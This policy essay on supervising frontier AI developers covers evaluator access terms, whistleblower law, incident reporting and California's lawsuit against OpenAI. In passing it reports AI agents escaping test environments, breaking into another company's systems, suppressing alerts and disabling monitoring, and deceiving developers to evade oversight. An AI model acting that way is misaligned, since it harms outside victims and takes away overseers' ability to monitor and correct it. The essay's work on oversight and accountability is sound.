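Some restrictions also protect secrets better than others. A ban on copying files makes theft harder without hiding anything from the evaluator. A list of employees approved to speak with evaluators may stop an engineer from revealing too much, but it also lets managers leave out the engineer who disagreed with them. A confidentiality agreement would address the risk of revealing too much without letting managers choose whom the evaluator hears from.

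### The first reports

None of the embedded teams seems to have published an assessment by late November 2026. Apollo plans two reports, one on whether training encouraged models to resist control and one on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone would detect such resistance.

METR published a report about Anthropic on November 5. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR interviewed employees and studied internal data that Anthropic supplied. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points (NDTV,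 *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

Anthropic made substantial redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes METR's disclosure that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a supervisor.

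METR also appears willing to criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence was too small and badly framed to reveal much about the risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. One case can't show that other companies would respond to criticism the same way.

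### Clauses a regulator should require

A regulator could let developers and evaluators negotiate the details but insist on the following terms.

1. The evaluator has the same access as the company's own risk staff, including internal messages and unreleased models, apart from a short written list of exceptions. If the contract instead listed what the evaluator may see, the company could leave out its riskiest model without ever having to refuse a request.

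2. The evaluator decides what to investigate and may follow evidence beyond the original plan. Otherwise the evaluator might have to stop when a problem found in one training run led to another run that the contract did not cover.

3. Any employee may speak to the evaluator in private without telling the company. This prevents managers from choosing the witnesses. The evaluator should still look for records that confirm what an employee claims.

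4. Only security staff looking for leaks may monitor what the evaluator reads, and they may not tell the teams under review. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust an evaluation fully when the evaluator lacks privacy. METR's team at Anthropic and the pilot researchers at OpenAI all used company devices, which could in principle reveal which transcripts interested them. Engineers who knew this could correct those cases and neglect the rest.

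5. The company may reject an individual evaluator only for a stated security risk or conflict of interest, and the evaluator's organisation may have no other significant business with the company. This stops the company from excluding a known critic or rewarding a lenient evaluator with other contracts.

6. The company has 14 days to request redactions, in categories set in advance, and the evaluator may then publish. Without a deadline, the company could delay a bad report until after it had released the model.

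7. The evaluator discloses every redaction, the reason for it and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material, while the supervisor receives the full text. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, offers a model. It opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. In a separate review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

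8. Every report lists what the evaluator asked for and did not receive. This keeps readers from assuming that the evaluator checked everything. *Audit Cards* (2025) provides a checklist that also covers who the evaluators were, how they worked and who reviewed the result.

9. The evaluator tests the fix for every serious weakness and publishes whether it worked. This would have answered the question that the OpenAI pilot left open.

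10. The company may not end the agreement early without giving the supervisor its reasons, and the evaluator may contact the supervisor at any time. A company could otherwise dismiss its evaluators just before they confirmed a problem, while a confidentiality clause kept them from warning anyone.

Developers could reasonably object that these terms expose their secrets to more people. The supervisor should therefore be able to approve extra protection for particular files, such as letting evaluators read them only in one room. It should refuse requests for protection from an embarrassing finding.

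### No power to compel

All of the 2026 agreements are voluntary, and evaluators can see only what the company lets them see. NPR describes the balance of power between the two sides as lopsided. An evaluator that leaves in protest loses its access to the company, so it may put up with repeated refusals.

When a company refuses an evaluator's request, a regulator can partly make up for the refusal by using its own powers. Suppose an evaluator asks for the records of a training run from March and the company refuses, citing security. The evaluator can publish the refusal but can't get the records. In Europe, the AI Office could use a list of refused requests to decide which documents to demand. California's SB 53 doesn't grant that power, so the refusal would probably stand there.

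## Use staff reports and incident reports

When a company refuses to give an evaluator the records of a training run, the engineers who worked on the run still know what happened. Employees are often the only people who can tell that a safety report is false. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills in eight ways, leaves out the two worst results and writes a report in which every sentence is true. Officials see six reassuring results, but the tester who ran all eight knows that two are missing and may remember the meeting at which a manager decided to drop them. If nobody took notes, inspectors can't learn from the records what the manager said.

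Employees can also reveal that a company knew about a danger. In October 2026 twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about warnings that two employees had reportedly given executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees said OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and executives reportedly answered that slower tests would put the release schedule at risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the lawmakers complained that OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand such behaviour since the attack. If the lawmakers are right, readers of the August reply would have needed help from inside the company to spot the omission.

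Fear makes staff reports much less likely. If 20 employees know about a hidden result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The companies' own managers revealed about a third of them. Employees uncovered 17% of the rest, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees kept quiet. Employees who knew of fraud had good reason to keep quiet, since 82% of the employees who were named as whistleblowers lost their jobs, quit under pressure or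 had their duties significantly changed.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. An American law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees in health care can often use this law because the government pays for so much treatment. Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may differ in other ways.

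Under a 2010 law, the SEC also pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. By September 2024 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits in health care, although critics object that rewards invite weak claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and just two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Two prolific senders are fairly easy to deal with, and they waste less of officials' time than thousands of people each sending one hopeless tip would. A false tip also earns nothing, because the SEC pays only when a case succeeds.

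A share of the fine would be a poor reward under California's SB 53. At 30% of the $1 million maximum, it would be $300,000, roughly a year's salary for a safety researcher, and a researcher who reports an employer might never work for a frontier developer again. The same share of a $2.1 billion European fine would be $630 million, but the EU offers no rewards. A supervisor could instead use the levy on developers to pay a fixed sum for any tip that its own checks confirm. An employee of a company that sells shares may already qualify for an SEC reward by exposing a false statement to investors.

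### The protection for AI staff

The table compares SB 53 with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, and with the EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but not contractors | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who could suffer at work | Employees and contractors |
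| What they may report | Violations of the Act; staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including attempts to defeat its purpose | Violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
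| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or the authorities; the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a manager |
| Remedy | Damages, legal fees and a court order against retaliation | Compensation and temporary protection under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

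SB 53's rules on proof favor employees. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, an employee has to show only that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. When deciding on a temporary order, a judge must also consider whether the dismissal frightens other staff.

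The law is weaker on who may report. The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections as the bill progressed, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that developers often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models. Contractors may therefore see the worst results and have no protection if they report them. LawAI also notes that a developer that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, although the employee can sue for more.

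Large developers in California must let staff report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who reported a monthly update and tell the directors about reports every quarter, except any director accused in a report. An employee can use this channel if they act in good faith, but LawAI warns that protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" the report. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

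Since November 2025, staff have been able to report a developer anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an encrypted channel. For the first eight months, people who used it did not yet have the EU whistleblower directive's protection against retaliation. An engineer in San Francisco may still find that protection hard to use, because it depends on the national law of an EU country.

### Dangers that break no law

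Suppose a developer designs a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it down. This makes the model harder to monitor, but no law forbids the design. In the EU, an engineer who reports the design may have no protection unless it breaches the AI Act. To be protected in California, the engineer must reasonably believe that the design creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk is that large.

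The federal bill would protect the engineer more clearly, because it covers substantial and specific dangers without requiring a minimum number of deaths. A company could fairly object that "substantial" is vague and that staff may report every technical disagreement. But a mistaken report does little harm, since officials can read it and close the case.

Protecting staff who report a danger is also of limited use if officials can't act on the report. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A supervisor with discretion could at least ask the developer how it plans to monitor the new model.

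SB 53 doesn't include outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report, and it doesn't protect the evaluators themselves. An engineer who tells METR that a test was rigged therefore has less protection than one who tells the attorney general, although METR may understand the problem sooner.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact with METR. All three had recently pressed for more caution.

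The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's investigators suspected that staff had passed secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had been hired by METR to help analyse the attack logs. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

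OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It also says it found a "significant breach of trust" that the employees' public letter did not mention (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but says their use of it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

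The former employees deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He responds that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He had shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but says he first removed company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

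Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, ignored her request to remove it, and dismissed her after she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for using an unapproved app to talk to METR's contractor, and sincerely believe that his views on safety played no part. Korbak could also be right that it would have forgiven a less critical employee. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls over ‘abrupt’ firing of OpenAI safety team members*, found that OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons. Companies often have good reasons to keep such matters private, but outsiders then can't judge whether the punishment fitted the offence.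 Evidence that might have cleared the researchers or confirmed OpenAI's suspicions was also lost when the messages disappeared.

SB 53 is the most relevant law. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate a serious incident, so they have a good argument that it gives them extra protection. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. If the three sued, a court would have to decide whether such warnings described a specific and substantial danger and reached someone the law names. If so, and if the warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it had independent reasons for firing them. If the court found that OpenAI had fired them only for their contact with METR or Greenblatt, the law would probably not help them.

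A supervisor could ask OpenAI for the investigation file without waiting for a lawsuit, and find out how the company treated other employees who used Signal. The company's explanation would look weak if it had only warned an engineer with no public views on safety for the same conduct, and much more convincing if it had dismissed others for similar breaches.

The dismissals may have silenced other staff, whether or not they were justified. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues fear the company will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, but OpenAI disputed that characterisation. The former employees also feared that OpenAI would cut its ties with METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, but it was narrower than the one METR had proposed.

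The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz calls this request a key early test in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A regulator could require every developer to publish such rules, including which apps staff may use and who may approve a conversation. It could also require any company that dismisses someone who works with evaluators to give written reasons and send the regulator a copy. The problem may extend beyond OpenAI. A former xAI engineer claims in a lawsuit that the company dismissed him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

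### What counts as an incident

Officials can use incident reports to check a developer's general claims. If a system card describes the company's test environments as secure, officials can check that claim against a list of the agents that escaped from them. People outside the company also see some incidents, and California must let members of the public report them, so officials can compare a victim's account with the developer's.

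| Law | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mainly death, injury or damage from a model; also some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | State officials, who may share it with other government bodies |
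| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious security breach | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The Code gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. These deadlines are for a first report, which the developer can correct later. An early report with gaps is more useful than a polished one that arrives later, because officials still have time to save the logs and warn other companies.

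A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law's definition of an incident excludes the event. In SB 53, California's legislature narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the definitions on FindLaw, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the Hugging Face attack, even though its agents broke into another company.

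The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. A broader reporting duty might have given the state those details without subpoenas. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Legislators could start by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers and any escape from a test environment, even if it did no damage.

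### What aviation learned about near misses

In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

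The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA asked the space agency NASA to run it. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. The programme has received more than two million reports.

A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. This doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Airlines and pilots must still report accidents to investigators. The confidential programme adds near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a mistake is.

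AI staff could send near misses to a similar body, separate from the supervisor. An engineer might report that an agent had found a way out of its test environment but stopped before using it. The body could then warn every developer to look for the same weakness. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because there are so few developers that a description of the software could identify the company. The body would sometimes have to publish the weakness without explaining how anyone found it.

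Officials should be more careful about giving companies the protection from punishment that pilots get for reporting mistakes. A pilot may die from a mistake, whereas a developer might save months by neglecting its safeguards and then report the resulting incident to escape a fine. Staff who report honest mistakes should be protected from punishment. A company that reports an incident promptly should pay a smaller fine than one that hides it, but it should still have to fix the problem, and it should get no reduction for a danger it knew about and ignored.

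### Make reporting less costly than hiding

A company that finds an intrusion nobody else has noticed will compare the cost of reporting it with the likely cost of hiding it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the company must expect exposure to cost at least ten times as much as reporting, or it will have a financial reason to hide the intrusion. If a public report would lose it $20 million in sales, it must expect to lose at least $200 million if caught, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million. If a confidential report would cost only $2 million, an expected loss of $20 million if caught would be enough. If better protection for staff also raised the chance of exposure to 40%, $5 million would be enough.

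Confidentiality also has a drawback, because customers can't avoid a company whose failures they never hear about. The law could therefore set a separate deadline for each audience. The developer would tell the victims at once so that they could protect themselves, and send officials a first report within 72 hours. It would publish an account of the incident once it had fixed the weakness, or after 90 days at the latest.

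Officials also have to protect the people who help them. Suppose a developer reports that its models escaped from test environments twice, and an engineer privately tells officials that it happened five times. If officials ask about the other three escapes, managers may guess who talked. Officials could instead ask every developer for all its security alerts since January, as part of a routine comparison, and check them for the other three. This also protects the company if the engineer is mistaken.

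## Respond when a developer has misled the supervisor

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 20 of 200 hacking tasks. An official then finds the log of an unreported run in which the same model completed 70. The developer may have hidden the result, or it may have discarded a faulty run and forgotten to mention it. The table lists what the supervisor can do, roughly in order of how much proof each step needs. If the model could do serious harm in the meantime, officials should restrict it first and investigate afterwards.

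| Step | Proof needed | Likely effect on what the developer reports next time |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | An unexplained discrepancy | Little, if officials do this every time |
| Decide whether the error was honest, careless or deliberate | Records and interviews that show who knew what | Encourages reports, if honest mistakes go unpunished |
| Require a correction | The statement was wrong, whoever was at fault | Encourages reports, if an early correction costs less than a late one |
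| Audit the developer's other claims | One careless or deliberate error | Discourages reports somewhat |
| Restrict release or internal deployment | The remaining evidence no longer supports that use | Discourages reports strongly, unless the developer knows how to end the restriction |
| Fine | The developer was careless or lied | Discourages reports, unless a developer that owns up pays much less |
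| Sue | Evidence that will persuade a judge | The developer's lawyers will probably check everything it tells officials |

The last column is a judgement based on the developer's incentives, since nobody has measured these effects on AI companies.

### Find out what happened

Officials should order the developer to preserve evidence before they ask about the missing run, because asking first would warn anyone who wanted to delete something. The order should cover the tested version of the model, the transcripts, the test code, staff messages and every draft of the report. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used a similarly wide scope in an unrelated inquiry into personalised prices in October 2026. Its orders define documents to include chats, employees' own devices and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and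 Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). Companies have 45 days to answer those orders. An AI developer could retrain or delete a model in that time, so the preservation order should take effect the day it is issued.

Officials next decide who, if anyone, was at fault. The error was honest if the report's author didn't know about the run and had looked in the sensible places. It was careless if the log sat in a shared folder that nobody opened, and deliberate if someone knew the result mattered and left it out. Drafts can help settle this. If a sentence about the 70 tasks appears in the second draft but not the third, officials can ask who removed it.

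A pattern of errors can show that a developer's process is biased. If mistakes were as likely to make the model look dangerous as safe, the chance of eight independent mistakes all making it look safe would be (1/2)^8, or about 0.4%. Such a pattern doesn't prove intent, because a team that rechecks only the results that make its model look dangerous would produce it too. If officials can't tell carelessness from deceit, they should treat the error as careless. They would still have reason to check the developer more closely, and they would avoid calling anyone a liar on weak evidence.

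### Correct the claim and contain the danger

Even a blameless developer should have to correct a wrong figure, and the correction should reach everyone who relied on the original, including customers and other regulators. A developer that finds its own honest mistake should pay no penalty, because a penalty would give it a financial reason not to look for mistakes.

If the error was careless or deliberate, officials should audit other claims by the same team or manager, and then a random sample of the rest. If four of a developer's 20 other claims are false, a random check of ten has only about a 4% chance of missing all four. A developer that reported its own error could face a narrower audit than one that waited for officials to find it.

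The supervisor can restrict the model as a precaution without proving that anyone lied. If the developer's safety case assumed 20 successes and the true figure is 70, the argument for release has failed. A ban on public release may not be enough, because staff could still use the model inside the company to write code and run experiments. But limiting internal deployment would also slow work on the next model, and officials would need access records to check compliance.

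An honest developer that reported 70 successes might face the same restriction, so the restriction alone gives developers no reason to be honest. The supervisor should let an honest developer end the restriction with new evidence of its own, but make one that lied wait for outsiders to repeat the tests.

A fine should take away at least what the developer gained by misleading the supervisor, for the reasons given in the calculations on deterrence. A lawsuit usually comes last because it is slow and makes it difficult for the supervisor and developer to talk informally. But where officials can't restrict a model themselves, as in California, a lawsuit may be the only way to get a binding order.

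### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. No court has tested the allegations, and the state makes them "based on information and belief", which means it believes them but does not claim to know them first-hand.

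IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the suit's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe training and testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to unauthorised access.

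The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and by assuring it that experiments ran under strict control with constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press reports that Attorney General Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

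An office that accuses a company of misleading the public should be more careful with its own wording than state officials have been with their best-known figure. In the complaint, they allege that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), they called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. If an agent briefly left its test environment and did nothing, that might be a loss of control, but few people would call it a cyber incident.

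The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. After the state sued, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He added that OpenAI had told affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. A judge could compare the subpoenas with OpenAI's answers and decide which account is more accurate.

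Pusateri also objected that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state may have good reasons for suing only OpenAI, such as the number of incidents or the quality of its answers. It should explain them, or other developers may conclude that OpenAI was sued for admitting the 80 cases.

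Bonta wants the court to order changes, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties. IBTimes UK reports a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would together owe $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million customers who read a misleading promise.

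### Why the suit relies on older law

The front page of the complaint doesn't list SB 53, California's frontier AI law, as one of its two legal grounds. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

Bonta likely has several reasons for relying on older law. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but promises about secure test environments may concern much smaller harms. It penalises a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, but the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored may not be part of that framework. It also lets the state seek a fine, whereas Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI works. Lawyers may also prefer a law that courts have interpreted many times.

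This suggests that SB 53 is too narrow to address the main safety failure of 2026, though not that it is useless. Even if the state won, a ruling about unfair competition would not give officials a right to inspect the next developer's logs.

Bonta's office also didn't cite California's false-advertising law on the front page, though it did in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against the carmakers Hyundai and Kia. The omission is weak evidence of strategy, since misleading statements can also count as unfair competition. But together with the nuisance claim, it may mean the state expects unsafe conduct to be easier to prove than deception.

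### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no false statement. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data.

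Much of what the public knows about the FTC inquiry comes from unnamed people. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) covers its announcement, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) covers the subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) and the later *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) give further details. *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026) summarises where the inquiry stood on November 4.

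| Reported fact | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | An FTC spokesperson, September 30 |
| The inquiry covers the whole industry and includes the evaluator METR | A senior FTC official whom Reuters did not name |
| OpenAI and Anthropic received civil subpoenas on October 14 | An FTC spokesperson |
| Each subpoena is over 50 pages long and asks for records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | One unnamed person who spoke to Axios |
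| Anthropic executives must testify, and people at other AI companies have received similar demands | An FTC spokesperson, October 26 |
| The inquiry had already lasted months when it became public | The New York Post |

The FTC had announced no formal action against either company by November 4, and a demand for documents or testimony doesn't mean anyone broke the law. OpenAI told Axios it would cooperate constructively. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

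The inquiry could make developers less willing to share information. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a White House group that has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, so a developer that complies may be informing the head of an agency that could sue it. METR's involvement could also discourage openness, because a company may show an evaluator less if it expects investigators to read the evaluator's notes. Congress could reduce both problems by sending incident reports to a separate body and limiting their use as evidence against a company that reported promptly. Investigators could still use whatever they found independently.

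The FTC's powers protect consumers, so they may not cover a false statement in a confidential report that no consumer reads. A supervisor therefore needs its own ban on false statements to officials.

### Why vague claims are hard to disprove

To show that a company deceived the public, officials must prove what it claimed and that the claim was false at the time. To show that the deception was deliberate, they must also prove that someone knew it was false. Outsiders can usually prove only what the company claimed from public documents. When the Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, it claimed personal knowledge of the company's public statements but pleaded everything else on information and belief.

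Words such as "robust" make the second step difficult too. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. Engineers might disagree about whether such monitoring is robust or reckless, and if an agent later escapes, the company can reply that robust monitoring sometimes fails. A promise of constant oversight would be easier to disprove, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. But "constant oversight" is the state's description of what OpenAI promised, so the court will need OpenAI's exact words.

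The hypothetical claims below show how a supervisor could make vague promises testable.

| Vague claim | Testable claim | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| "Our safeguards are robust" | "In May, ten experts each spent 40 hours attacking the version we sell, and none obtained a full recipe for any of 12 pathogens" | The experts' logs |
| "The model is low risk" | "It completed at most 20 of these 200 hacking tasks in every run we made" | The log of a run with a higher score |
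| "We test in secure environments" | "No agent has reached the internet without permission since January 1" | Records of network traffic |
| "We monitor our agents constantly" | "A person reviews every serious alert within 15 minutes" | The times of the alerts and reviews |

The date on a statement determines which evidence can be used to judge it, because a test environment may be secure in May and vulnerable in July. A signature identifies someone who had a duty to find out whether the statement was true, so officials don't have to work out which of 300 employees approved it.

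Precise claims can still mislead. For example, the ten experts might have had little experience with AI models, so the developer should also state who they were. Companies will avoid precise claims if each one adds legal risk, so a supervisor should prescribe the questions and require an answer to each, even if the true answer is "we don't know".

### Whether executives should certify safety reports

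The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and finance chief of each listed American company to certify its financial reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no materially false statement or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes adapting personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls to AI developers.

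Certification would help when a manager could gain from a lie while the shareholders would pay the fine. It would also give executives a reason to ask questions. A chief executive who has to certify that a report includes every hacking test will probably ask the head of testing to confirm it in writing, and that person will ask the team. If the report turns out to be false, investigators can follow these confirmations back to whoever knew.

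Officials can pursue an executive even without certification. Florida named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in a lawsuit that includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October, OpenAI responded to state lawsuits over ChatGPT by telling reporters that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. In a case like Florida's, the state has to show how the executive was connected to each statement, and a signed certificate would establish that connection.

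An executive's certificate should cover facts, such as which version of the model the developer tested, whether the report includes every run, and how many incidents the company knows about. An executive who certified that a model was safe would be guessing, because nobody has rules on what makes a model safe that are comparable to accountants' detailed rules on what counts as revenue. Prosecutors could rarely prove that the guess was dishonest.

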